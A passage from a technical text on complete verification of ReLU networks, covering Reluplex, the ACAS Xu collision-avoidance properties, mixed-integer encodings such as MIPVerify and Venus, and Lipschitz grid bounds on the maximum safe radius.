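| 4. Pivot s1 with x, update s1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5. Pivot s2 with z2, update s2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After step 2 every variable is within its bounds, so plain simplex would stop and report a solution. But h1 is 0.5 while z1 is 0, which violates the ReLU constraint. Step 3 repairs the ReLU but breaks the first equation's bound, and the last two steps carry the correction back to the input and forward to the second ReLU. The final values, with x = 0.5 and y = 0.5, satisfy every constraint, and Reluplex found them without splitting into cases on whether either neuron was active.

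### Derived bounds and conflicts

A proof that no solution exists depends more on bounds. Each equation in the tableau bounds its basic variable, because the variables on the right are themselves bounded. Reluplex computes these bounds by interval arithmetic on whatever equations the pivots have produced, so bounds can propagate from the outputs back to the inputs as well as forwards.

Tighter bounds can show whether a ReLU is active or inactive without a split. The neuron must be active if the lower bound of z or h is above 0, and inactive if the upper bound of z is below 0. Katz and colleagues found that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, derived bounds often determined the state of all the others. Simplex programs usually derive bounds sparingly because it takes time, but here avoiding splits saved more time than deriving the bounds took.

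Derived bounds also reveal a contradiction when a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound. If this happens within a case created by a split, the solver abandons the case. Conflict analysis traces the contradiction to the split that caused it. If a contradiction found after eight nested splits follows from the fifth, for example, the solver can undo splits eight, seven and six at once, without exploring their other halves.

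The solver can also save time by deliberately narrowing the bounds. If z can fall only slightly below 0, the solver may assume that it doesn't and treat the neuron as active. Any solution it finds this way also satisfies the original query, but the original query may still have a solution if this search finds none.

### The example network at radius 0.25

For δ = 0.25, both inputs lie between 0.25 and 0.75. The backward variables are z1 = x1 − x2 and z2 = x1 + x2 − 1. Both lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so h1 and h2 are each at most 0.5. The solver searches for an input with label B, which requires h1 + h2 ≥ 0.6.

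Since h2 contributes at most 0.5, h1 must be at least 0.1. By the same argument, h2 must be at least 0.1. Both neurons are therefore active, so h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = x1 + x2 − 1. Adding these equations gives h1 + h2 = 2x1 − 1, so x1 must be at least 0.8. It would have to move by at least 0.3 from its original value, but the region allows only 0.25. The query is therefore unsatisfiable, which proves without a split that the network is robust at this radius.

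To derive a contradiction from bounds, the solver needs the equation that relates x1 to the sum of h1 and h2. The separate limits h1 ≥ 0.1 and h2 ≥ 0.1 imply only that x1 ≥ 0.6, which is not a contradiction. But once the solver has established that both neurons are active, the remaining problem is linear, so simplex will find the contradiction even without the bound from that equation.

The argument works for every δ below 0.3, which is the maximum safe radius. Plain interval arithmetic certified only half that radius because it computed bounds forwards from the inputs without using the requirement on the output. At δ = 0.3, the lower bounds on h1 and h2 fall to 0 and no longer fix the neurons as active, and the query has a solution at (0.8, 0.5).

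### Soundness and completeness

Katz and colleagues proved that the rules are sound and complete. Any solution Reluplex reports is correct because it has checked every bound and every ReLU condition, and pivots don't change the solutions of the equations. If a solution exists, derived bounds never exclude it, and whenever the solver splits a ReLU, the solution satisfies at least one of the two cases. That case cannot end in a contradiction, so if every case does, no solution exists.

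Completeness in this proof means only that some way of applying the rules leads to an answer. Splitting every ReLU at the start and running simplex on each resulting linear problem always gives an answer, but it would take far too long on a real network. The limit on repairs also guarantees termination, because the solver must eventually split any ReLU it keeps repairing.

The 2017 version of ReluSplit changes only the bound on z, and z ≥ 0 alone does not force h to equal z. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* closes this small gap by adding h = z to the active case and h = 0 to the inactive one.

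The theorems assume exact arithmetic. The program used floating-point numbers for speed, with safeguards that limited rounding errors but did not rule out a wrong verdict.

### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The original design used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which is uncomfortably large for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers replaced the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude (nine values).

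Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle at which the intruder appears, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system chooses the option with the lowest score. Engineers had tested earlier designs in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot prove that a design is safe in every encounter.

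Before the main study, Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and Gurobi, a commercial optimizer. They ran eight simple queries on two of the networks, each to check whether a particular output could reach a given value, and limited each run to four hours.

| Solver | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 seconds |
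| MathSat | 2 of 8 | 34 and 163 minutes |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1 second each |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' results to their exact arithmetic and lack of direct support for ReLUs. Gurobi was quick on queries that needed no case splits but timed out on the rest. The comparison is limited because all eight queries had solutions, so it did not test how well the solvers prove that none exists. The mixed-integer program given to Gurobi also used the same very large constant for every ReLU, rather than bounds suited to each neuron.

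For each of the ten properties in the main study, Reluplex searched for an input that violated it. The times and splits below exclude runs that timed out.

| | Requirement | Result | Hours | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | holds for 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 109.6 | 1,522,384 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23.0 | 372,903 |
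| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | holds for 42 | 7.8 | 52,080 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | holds for 42 | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | holds for 1 | 5.4 | 58,914 |
| 6 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | holds for 1 | 50.1 | 548,496 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | timeout for 1 | – | – |
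| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | fails for 1 | 11.1 | 116,697 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advice "weak right": "strong left" | holds for 1 | 27.7 | 227,002 |
| 10 | Intruder far away, another network: "clear of conflict" | holds for 1 | 5.5 | 88,520 |

Reluplex settled 166 of the 171 cases in about ten days of computing. It never came near the worst case of 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and the deepest nesting of splits was 69 levels, on property 8.

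The two properties failed for different reasons. The violations of property 2 were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, so the requirement was at fault. The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, in which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it.

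Several of the proofs cover only a small part of the possible encounters. Property 5, for example, allows the relative heading to vary by 0.005 radians, about 0.3 degrees. Property 7, which allows every angle and heading and the full range of distances and speeds, was too hard for the solver.

The ten properties still serve as a benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the report of an annual contest between verifiers, notes that the original runs took from seconds to days and that some never finished. Times in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) are much shorter. On one typical case, six verifiers took between 1.7 and 19 seconds to prove that the property held. Hardware has also changed, so better algorithms don't account for all of the speedup. Later SMT-based verifiers,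 such as Marabou and NeuralSAT, still combine case splits with derived bounds.

### Local robustness and the maximum safe radius

Katz and colleagues also tested the local robustness of one of the ACAS Xu networks at five arbitrarily chosen inputs and five radii. The times are in seconds.

| Input | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.075 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | robust (57) | robust (609) | not robust (24) | not robust (239) | not robust (135) |
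| 2 | robust (5) | robust (57) | robust (285) | robust (1,167) | robust (5,880) |
| 3 | robust (1) | robust (53) | robust (99) | robust (436) | robust (863) |
| 4 | robust (7) | robust (656) | not robust (1,168) | not robust (977) | not robust (2) |
| 5 | robust (6) | robust (221) | robust (1,331) | robust (4,344) | robust (14,560) |

Proofs took longer as the radius grew. For input 5, the time rose from six seconds to four hours. In a small region, most neurons stay active or inactive, and derived bounds quickly determine which. A larger region leaves more neurons to split. The time to find an adversarial example shows no such pattern, because the solver can stop as soon as it finds one.

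The table also gives bounds on the maximum safe radius. For inputs 1 and 4 it lies between 0.025 and 0.05, and for the other three it is above 0.1. Binary search can narrow an interval like the first, because robustness at one radius implies robustness at every smaller one. Each query tests the midpoint of the interval and eliminates at least half of it. A query eliminates more than half if it finds an adversarial example closer than the radius tested.

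Suppose an attack on the example network has found an adversarial example at distance 0.4. A query at 0.2 proves robustness, one at 0.3 finds an adversarial example, and one at 0.25 proves robustness. The radius now lies between 0.25 and 0.3. At most six more queries narrow this interval to less than 0.001.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used this search to measure how close an attack comes to the best possible result. The attack, by Carlini and Wagner, uses gradients to search for a nearby adversarial example. The network classified MNIST digits with 97% accuracy and had only 72 hidden neurons. For each of ten images and each of the nine wrong labels, Carlini and colleagues started from the attack's result and had Reluplex look for closer examples until the bracket was smaller than 0.001. They repeated this with a second distance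 measure and with a second network that had undergone adversarial training, in which the training data includes adversarial examples generated during training.

| Network | Distance | Searches completed | Average distance, attack | Average distance, nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Standard | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 |
| Adversarially trained | L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
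| Adversarially trained | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

Measured in L∞, the nearest adversarial examples were on average about 12% closer than those the attack had found. In some cases they were 30% or 40% closer, because the attack initially followed the gradient away from them. Such an attack therefore usually overestimates the safe radius slightly, and occasionally by a lot.

Carlini and colleagues also used the search to evaluate adversarial training without depending on any particular attack. In the 35 cases that Reluplex completed for both networks in L∞, adversarial training raised the average distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. They found no sign that the network had overfitted to one attack, as Bastani and colleagues' retrained network had. However, adversarial training shortened this distance in seven of the 35 cases, by 12.8% on average.

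These figures come from ten images and a very small network, and cover the cases that Reluplex finished. The adversarially trained network was much easier to verify, and Carlini and colleagues could not explain why. They checked whether fewer of its neurons switched between active and inactive on the way to the adversarial example, and found no significant difference.

### Which networks and properties fit

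Reluplex accepts properties made up of linear constraints on the inputs and outputs. An L∞ region can be written directly as an upper and a lower bound on each input. With more than two labels, the query has to allow for any of the wrong labels, which introduces an "or". Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a solver can check each wrong label separately and in parallel.

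Running Reluplex on five machines instead of one sped up checks of a stricter form of local robustness, in which no score may change by ε or more within the region. For one ACAS Xu input with ε = 0.03, five machines proved the property in two and a half hours, while one machine took more than ten. With ε = 0.02 the property failed, and using five machines cut the time from about two hours to 13 minutes because the search could stop at the first violation.

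Other piecewise linear functions fit if ReLUs can express them. Carlini and colleagues use two identities:

max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y

|x| = ReLU(2x) − x

The first covers max-pooling layers and the second covers L1 distances. But an L1 region needs an extra ReLU for every input, so an MNIST image adds 784 to the 72 already in Carlini and colleagues' network. This helps explain why so few of their L1 searches finished. L2 distances cannot be encoded this way because they involve squares.

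Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid don't fit either, unless piecewise linear approximations replace them. Kuper and colleagues were working on such approximations in 2018 and noted that attempts to verify sigmoid networks had scaled far less well. A proof about the approximation carries over to the original network only if it accounts for the difference between the two. The verifier can leave out the softmax function, which many classifiers apply to their final scores, because it preserves the order of the scores.

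Convolutional layers compute weighted sums and therefore fit the theory, but the original tool did not accept them. *Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies Reluplex only to the fully connected layers at the end of a network. The region it checks surrounds the values that enter those layers, rather than the pixels. For one image of a 6, the label could not change within a radius of 0.2, but at 0.3 Reluplex found values that the network classified as a 5. The method then calculates backwards through the pooling and convolutional layers to find a matching image, and discards the result if there is none. As with DLV in hidden layers, a "robust" verdict covers a region of intermediate values, and it is unclear which changes to the pixels stay inside it.

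Network size was the main practical limit. In 2017, Reluplex could verify local robustness for networks of several hundred neurons. For global robustness, which requires two copies of the network in one query, the limit was a few dozen neurons. Kuper and colleagues also found that networks with many narrow layers were generally easier to verify than those with a few wide ones.

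## Mixed-integer linear programming

Lomuscio and Maganti translate the network into a mixed-integer linear program and pass it to Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, instead of using a purpose-built solver like Reluplex. Gurobi had solved only three of the eight test queries set by Katz and colleagues. The translation needs four inequalities and one extra variable for each ReLU. It is exact, but Gurobi's running time depends heavily on a constant in those inequalities.

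### Linear programs and branch and bound

A linear program minimizes or maximizes a linear expression, the objective, subject to linear constraints. The simplex method first finds values that satisfy the constraints, as in Reluplex, and then pivots until the objective cannot improve.

Linear constraints alone cannot describe a ReLU, so the encoding adds a binary variable (0 or 1) that selects one of the neuron's two cases. A linear program with such variables is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP).

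Optimizers solve these programs by branch and bound. They first let each binary variable take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program called the LP relaxation. The relaxation allows every solution of the original program and some others, so its minimum is never above the true one. If all the binary variables in the relaxation's solution are 0 or 1, it also solves the original program. Otherwise, the optimizers pick a variable with a fractional value and create two subproblems, one with the variable fixed at 0 and one with it fixed at 1. They then solve the relaxation of each and split again where necessary.

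The optimizer can drop a subproblem if its relaxation has no solution, or if its bound is no better than a solution already found. A verifier that only needs the sign of the margin can also drop any subproblem whose lower bound is positive. Subproblems that need no further splitting are the leaves of the search. There may be as many as 2ⁿ leaves with n binary variables, but a tight relaxation lets the optimizer stop much earlier.

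### Four inequalities for one ReLU

For a neuron with weighted sum z, output h and binary variable d, Lomuscio and Maganti write:

h ≥ z

h ≤ z + M·d

h ≥ 0

h ≤ M·(1 − d)

M is a sufficiently large constant, known as a big-M constant. If d = 0, the first two inequalities force h = z. The third then requires z ≥ 0, so the neuron is active, and the fourth requires only h ≤ M. If d = 1, the last two force h = 0. The first then requires z ≤ 0, so the neuron is inactive, and the second requires only z ≥ −M.

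The program for a whole network contains these inequalities for every ReLU, and linear constraints describing a set of inputs and a set of outputs. Theorem 1 of the paper states that the program has a feasible solution exactly when some input in the first set produces an output in the second. If such an input exists, the values the network computes from it satisfy all the inequalities. Conversely, the inequalities force every h in a feasible solution to equal ReLU(z), so the input in that solution produces the output.

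Only the first half of this argument needs M to be large. An M that is too small can therefore make the program infeasible when it should have a solution, but it can't produce a false counterexample.

Local robustness is a special case of this reachability question. As with Reluplex, each wrong label can be checked with a separate program, so a classifier with ten labels needs nine programs and is robust if all nine are infeasible.

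### Choosing M

The example network is not robust at radius 0.35. The weighted sums of both neurons range from −0.7 to 0.7, so M must be at least 0.7. If M is set to 0.25, the inequalities exclude every input for which either weighted sum is above 0.25 or below −0.25. Among the remaining inputs, h1 + h2 is at most 0.5, but label B requires 0.6. The program is therefore infeasible, and the verifier wrongly reports that the network is robust. The excluded inputs include (0.85, 0.5), where h1 = h2 = 0.35 and the margin is −0.1. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) proves that any constant below the valid bound cuts off a real value of the neuron.

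An M that is too large leaves the exact solution unchanged but weakens the relaxation. When d can be fractional, the two upper limits on h are least restrictive where they meet, which gives

h ≤ (z + M)/2

At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows anything up to M/2.

At radius 0.25, the smallest valid M is 0.5. The weighted sums are a − b and a + b, where a and b are again the changes to x1 and x2. The relaxed upper limits on h1 and h2 add up to a + M, which is at most 0.25 + M, so the relaxation gives a lower bound of 0.6 − 0.25 − M on the margin. This bound is −0.15 with M = 0.5 and −9.65 with M = 10. Neither bound proves robustness, so the optimizer has to branch.

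| Neurons fixed | Lower bound, M = 0.5 | Lower bound, M = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 | −9.65 |
| h1 inactive | 0.10 | −4.65 |
| h1 active | −0.15 | −4.90 |
| h1 active, h2 active | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| h1 inactive, h2 active | not needed | 0.10 |
| h1 inactive, h2 inactive | not needed | 0.60 |

With M = 0.5, the branch where h1 is inactive needs no further splitting. Splitting the other branch on h2 completes the search with three leaves, all at the exact minimum of 0.1. With M = 10, the bounds are useless until both neurons are fixed, so the search has to visit all four combinations. The difference here is only one leaf, but in a network with hundreds of ReLUs, a search that cannot stop early will not finish in practice.

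For smaller regions, the relaxation may suffice without branching. With M = 2δ, its bound is 0.6 − 3δ, which proves robustness for every δ below 0.2. The limit for interval arithmetic is 0.15, and the true limit is 0.3.

### Finding the nearest adversarial example

An optimizer can also find the maximum safe radius directly, without the binary search that Reluplex needs. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) minimizes the distance to the original input, subject to the constraint that the label is wrong. For the L∞ distance, it minimizes an added variable that must be at least as large as the change in every coordinate. The L1 distance needs one such variable for each coordinate. The L2 distance, which Reluplex cannot express, requires a solver that accepts quadratic objectives.

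In the example network, the program minimizes ε subject to |x1 − 0.5| ≤ ε, |x2 − 0.5| ≤ ε, the eight ReLU inequalities and h1 + h2 ≥ 0.6. The minimum is 0.3, reached at (0.8, 0.5) among other inputs. Computing the exact radius weakens the relaxation because, without a fixed radius, M must be valid for all inputs between 0 and 1, which raises it from 0.5 to 1.

### The experiments of 2017

Lomuscio and Maganti first tested a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. At each step, the network receives the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. It has three hidden layers of 16 ReLUs and outputs one score for pushing the cart left and one for pushing it right.

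They checked four requirements. The first required the score for pushing right to exceed the score for pushing left by at least 100 when the cart was at rest in the centre and the pole leaned five degrees to the right. The second extended this to a range of similar states. The third and fourth required the score for pushing right to be higher by at least 10 when the cart was near the left end of its track.

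Gurobi proved the first three properties. For the fourth, which covered a wider range of speeds and angles, it found a violation in under a second. The cart was 2.0 units left of centre on a track that ends at 2.4, and was still moving left. The pole leaned slightly to the right. The controller pushed left, although the cart's position and the pole's angle were both reasons to push right. Anyone can confirm the fault by running the network on this state. The violation is a single bad decision, and the analysis did not cover whether the cart would then leave the track.

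The other experiments measured how the method scales.

| Network | Layer sizes | Longest time for a query (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 4, 16, 16, 16, 2 | 0.04 |
| Mountain car | 2, 50, 190, 3 | 0.06 |
| Pendulum | 3, 32, 32, 32, 1 | 0.65 |
| Acrobot | 6, 64, 168, 3 | 47.28 |
| Reuters news topics | 1000, 512, 46 | 40.30 |
| MNIST, dense layers only | 4608, 128, 10 | 8.54 |

The acrobot is a two-link arm that has to swing itself upright. The four groups of queries on the same acrobot network took from about half a second to 47 seconds, so the time depends on the query as well as the size of the network. Lomuscio and Maganti attribute the slowest cases to the large part of the input space that the solver had to search.

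The last two results are weaker than the layer sizes suggest. For the Reuters network, which sorts news articles by topic, they fixed all but 50 of the 1,000 inputs. For MNIST, they left out the convolutional and pooling layers, so the program searched over the 4,608 values that enter the dense layers rather than the pixels. In both cases they used Gurobi to find an input that produces an output they already knew was possible. These tests therefore did not measure how well Gurobi proves that no solution exists, and neither did the eight queries in Katz and colleagues' comparison of solvers. The paper also reports the MNIST time as 8.54 seconds in its table but just over two seconds in the text.

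### Were linear-programming solvers too slow?

Gurobi often timed out in Katz and colleagues' comparison, and they concluded that linear-programming solvers could not handle neural networks. Lomuscio and Maganti objected that the comparison used a much less efficient translation than theirs. They wrote that the comparison stopped at 300 ReLUs, while their own method handled more than 500 "with ease".

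That figure is inconclusive because the network with more than 500 ReLUs was the Reuters one, which has a single hidden layer, whereas the collision-avoidance networks have six. The difference between the translations also explains little. Katz and colleagues used two binary variables per ReLU where Lomuscio and Maganti used one, but the two had to add up to 1, so an optimizer can easily eliminate one. Both groups used a single large M for the whole network. Lomuscio and Maganti said that a proper comparison would have to wait until Katz and colleagues had released all their data.

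Tjeng and colleagues provided better evidence that the translation matters. Their verifier, MIPVerify, also uses Gurobi, but it found nearest adversarial examples for small MNIST classifiers 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex did. The Reluplex times came from another group's paper, so the computers may have differed, but different hardware would not explain such a large gap. The choice of optimizer also mattered. On one MNIST network, MIPVerify took 3.5 seconds per image with Gurobi, 19 with the open-source solver Cbc and 36 with GLPK, which is also open source.

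### Tighter bounds in MIPVerify

MIPVerify replaces M with a separate lower bound l and upper bound u for each neuron. The two inequalities that contained M become

h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

h ≤ u·a

where a = 1 now means that the neuron is active. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that this version, too, is exact as long as the bounds are valid.

Separate bounds help most when a neuron's range is asymmetric around zero. If z lies between −10 and 1, a single constant has to be 10, and at z = 0 the relaxation allows h to reach 5. With l = −10 and u = 1, the limit falls to about 0.91. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the neuron is stable, meaning that it stays active or inactive throughout the region, and needs no binary variable. Only unstable ReLUs, whose bounds allow both states, can require a split.

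Interval arithmetic computes the bounds quickly, but they are loose. Minimizing and maximizing each neuron's weighted sum over the LP relaxation of the earlier layers gives tighter bounds, but requires solving two linear programs per neuron. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) describes this approach as scaling badly to large and deep networks.

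Tjeng and colleagues combine the two methods and call this progressive bounds tightening. MIPVerify first computes the interval bounds for each neuron. It then solves the linear programs only for neurons that these bounds do not show to be stable, because tighter bounds would not improve the encoding of a stable neuron. The first hidden layer requires no linear programs, since the inputs vary independently and the interval bounds are already the best possible. MIPVerify also eliminates any label whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another label.

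To measure each idea's effect, they removed the ideas one at a time and checked an MNIST network at an L∞ radius of 0.1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Version | Average seconds per image | Images timed out |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.5 | 0% |
| No interval bounds first | 7.8 | 0% |
| Bounds computed for all possible images, not just the region | 58.0 | 0.47% |
| One constant per neuron instead of separate l and u | 4,598 | 3% |

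The third row excludes about an hour spent computing bounds that all the images could share. Returning to a single constant per neuron made the method about 1,300 times slower, and nearly all the extra time went into computing bounds. Loose bounds on one layer loosen those on the next, so the effect grows with depth. This version was still less crude than the 2017 encodings because it chose a constant for each neuron.

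With the full method, Tjeng and colleagues determined whether this network was robust on each image in the MNIST test set. They found that 4.38% of the images were either already misclassified (1.89%) or had an adversarial example within the radius, and proved the rest robust. The best previous limits on this percentage were a lower limit of 4.11%, from an attack called projected gradient descent, and an upper limit of 5.82%, from an incomplete verifier. The run took about ten hours on eight processors.

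The attack did much worse at larger radii. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.4, the error measured with the attack was 39.22%, but the exact error was 48.98%. Since 26.13% of the images were misclassified without any change, the attack missed about 43% of the correctly classified images that had an adversarial example.

The number of ReLUs in a network was a poor guide to how hard it was to verify. The following averages are for networks that Tjeng and colleagues checked on MNIST at radius 0.1, all of which had been trained for robustness in some way.

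| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Linear-program bound on the error | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional | Adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 |
| Large convolutional | Linear-program bound on the error | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 |
| Two hidden layers | Adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 3.7 |
| One hidden layer | Semidefinite bound on the error | 500 | 298 | 312.4 |

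The network with 500 ReLUs took almost seven times as long to verify as the one with 48,064, because more than half of its ReLUs were unstable and MIPVerify could not rule out any of the wrong labels in advance. Setting the smallest 80% of the weights in the smaller network's first layer and the smallest 25% in its second layer to zero cut the average time from 312 to 70 seconds, while the error on unchanged images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

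The largest network in the study had 107,496 ReLUs and classified CIFAR-10 photographs. MIPVerify timed out on only 0.31% of the images. But training for robustness had left this network with an error rate of 72.93% on unchanged images, so the result is weak evidence of how MIPVerify would perform on large networks that are also accurate.

### Stronger inequalities

Even with the best possible l and u, the relaxation loses information. Its inequalities for a neuron depend on the inputs only through the weighted sum z, but some inputs with the same z allow a tighter bound on the output than others. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of h = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5) with both inputs between 0 and 1. At (1, 0) the output is 0, but the relaxation allows 0.25. The inequality h ≤ 0.5·x2 is true of the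 neuron's actual output for every input in this range, and adding it to the relaxation excludes 0.25 at (1, 0).

The gap can become very large. For a neuron that sums n inputs, each between −γ and γ, Anderson and colleagues describe a point where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows γn/2. With 784 pixels as inputs and γ = 0.1, the gap is 39.2.

They derive the complete set of linear inequalities for a ReLU whose inputs lie in a box. No linear constraints on the same variables can give a tighter relaxation of a single neuron. For the example network at radius 0.25, the set includes

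h1 ≤ 0.25 − b

h2 ≤ 0.25 + b

Adding these inequalities gives h1 + h2 ≤ 0.5, so the margin is at least 0.1. This is the exact minimum, and the optimizer reaches it without branching. The inequalities contain b, the change to x2, so they capture that h1 and h2 depend on x2 in opposite directions, which interval arithmetic and the ordinary relaxation both ignore. In deeper networks this tighter relaxation is generally not exact, because combining the tightest relaxation of each neuron does not necessarily give the tightest relaxation of the whole network.

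A neuron with n inputs has 2ⁿ of these inequalities, too many to write down. Anderson and colleagues therefore start with the ordinary encoding and solve its relaxation. They then search, in time proportional to n, for the inequality that the solution violates most, add it to the program as a cutting plane, and repeat.

They tested the method on an MNIST network with 692 ReLUs and 97.2% accuracy. They ran 100 queries, each to determine whether changing a given image within a radius of 0.1 could make the network assign it a given wrong label. The average time fell from 1,233 seconds to 174. With the ordinary encoding, Gurobi failed to finish 79 of the queries within the 30-minute limit, even using its general-purpose cutting planes. On a second network, trained to favour small weights, the average fell from 435 seconds to 9.

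### NSVerify and Venus

The tool built on Lomuscio and Maganti's encoding became known as NSVerify. Their group next studied how a controller behaves over time, which the cart-pole study had left open. In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) examine whether a network and its environment can reach an unwanted state after one step, a fixed number of steps or any number of steps. They write the network and the environment's response as one large mixed-integer program. This requires the environment to follow linear rules, but a second ReLU network can approximate an environment that doesn't.

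The group's later verifier, Venus, is designed to avoid checking combinations of neuron states that cannot occur. In *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020) give the example of a second-layer neuron that subtracts one first-layer output from another. If the subtracted neuron is inactive, the weighted sum cannot be negative, so the second-layer neuron must be active. Each such dependency rules out one of the four combinations of two neurons' states, and therefore a quarter of all combinations in the network.

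Few dependencies hold across the whole input region. Venus therefore looks for them during branch and bound, when some neurons are already fixed and the bounds on the others are tighter. It adds each dependency it finds to the program as a constraint. It also splits the input region into parts and solves a separate program for each. Botoeva and colleagues report that Venus was at least ten times faster than competing tools on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the collision-avoidance networks.

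In *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Dependency-Based Branching*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2021) later used dependencies to decide which neuron to split. The resulting subproblems need fewer binary variables, and the paper reports a 145% performance gain on fully connected networks over the best complete verifiers of the time.

### Mixed-integer programming in 2025 and 2026

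According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), all the top tools in recent verification competitions combine branch and bound with fast methods for computing bounds. The fastest verifiers no longer use a mixed-integer optimizer on the whole network, because even Gurobi generally fails to produce accurate bounds from the full encoding when there are hundreds of unstable neurons (*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, 2025).

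The paper's remedy is to keep binary variables for selected unstable ReLUs and relax the others. Any lower bound on the margin from this partial program is still valid because relaxing a neuron only adds possible behaviour. In the example network at radius 0.25, keeping the binary variable for h1 alone leaves the bound at −0.15, the same as with no binary variables, so whether a partial program improves the bound depends on which neurons keep their binary variables.

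Mixed-integer verifiers, in turn, now often take their bounds l and u from symbolic interval propagation, as Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*. Symbolic interval propagation bounds each neuron by linear functions of the inputs instead of by two numbers, so it keeps some of the dependencies that plain intervals lose. The paper's version skips the remaining calculations for a neuron once it has proved the neuron stable. This made computing the bounds up to 40% faster on large image classifiers without loosening them.

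## Replacing the region by a grid with a bounded error

DLV's search can miss an adversarial example that lies between the points it tests. Wu and colleagues address this with a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much an output can change per unit of change in the input. If a point has a large margin, the label cannot change close to that point, because the constant limits how fast the margin can fall. With enough such points in a grid, the areas around them cover the whole region. The method needs only the network's outputs and the constant, so it also works for layers that Reluplex cannot express.

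### From one point to its neighbourhood

In the example network, the margin changes by at most 2 per unit of L∞ distance, whichever neurons are active, so the Lipschitz constant K is 2. If a point has margin m, every input less than m/K away from it has the same label.

At the original input, m/K is 0.6/2 = 0.3, which is the maximum safe radius. One evaluation is enough here because the margin falls at rate K all the way to the nearest adversarial example. In most networks the margin falls more slowly for at least part of the way, so a single evaluation certifies a radius smaller than the maximum safe radius. A grid recovers some of the difference by measuring the margin again at other points.

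### The grid theorem

The grid consists of all inputs in the region whose coordinates each differ from the original by a whole multiple of the spacing τ. The inputs furthest from their nearest grid point are at the centres of the cells, where every coordinate is τ/2 from the nearest grid value. This largest distance is called the covering radius. Wu and colleagues write the diagonal of a cell as d(k,τ), where k is the distance measure, so the covering radius is d(k,τ)/2. It depends on the number of coordinates n, except in L∞.

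| Distance | Covering radius | With 784 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | nτ/2 | 392τ |
| L2 | √n · τ/2 | 14τ |
| L∞ | τ/2 | 0.5τ |

The finite maximum safe radius is the distance from the original input to the nearest adversarial example on the grid. If the grid contains none, Wu and colleagues set it to a value just above the radius of the region.

A grid point is a misclassification aggregator if it is misclassified whenever any input within the covering radius is. So if the point has the original label, every input within that radius does too.

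Suppose that every grid point is a misclassification aggregator. The true radius cannot exceed the grid answer, because adversarial examples on the grid are also adversarial examples in the region. Nor can it be smaller by more than d(k,τ)/2. If it were, the grid point nearest to the closest adversarial example would be misclassified too, and it would be closer to the original than the grid answer. This is impossible, because the grid answer is the distance to the nearest misclassified grid point. Therefore

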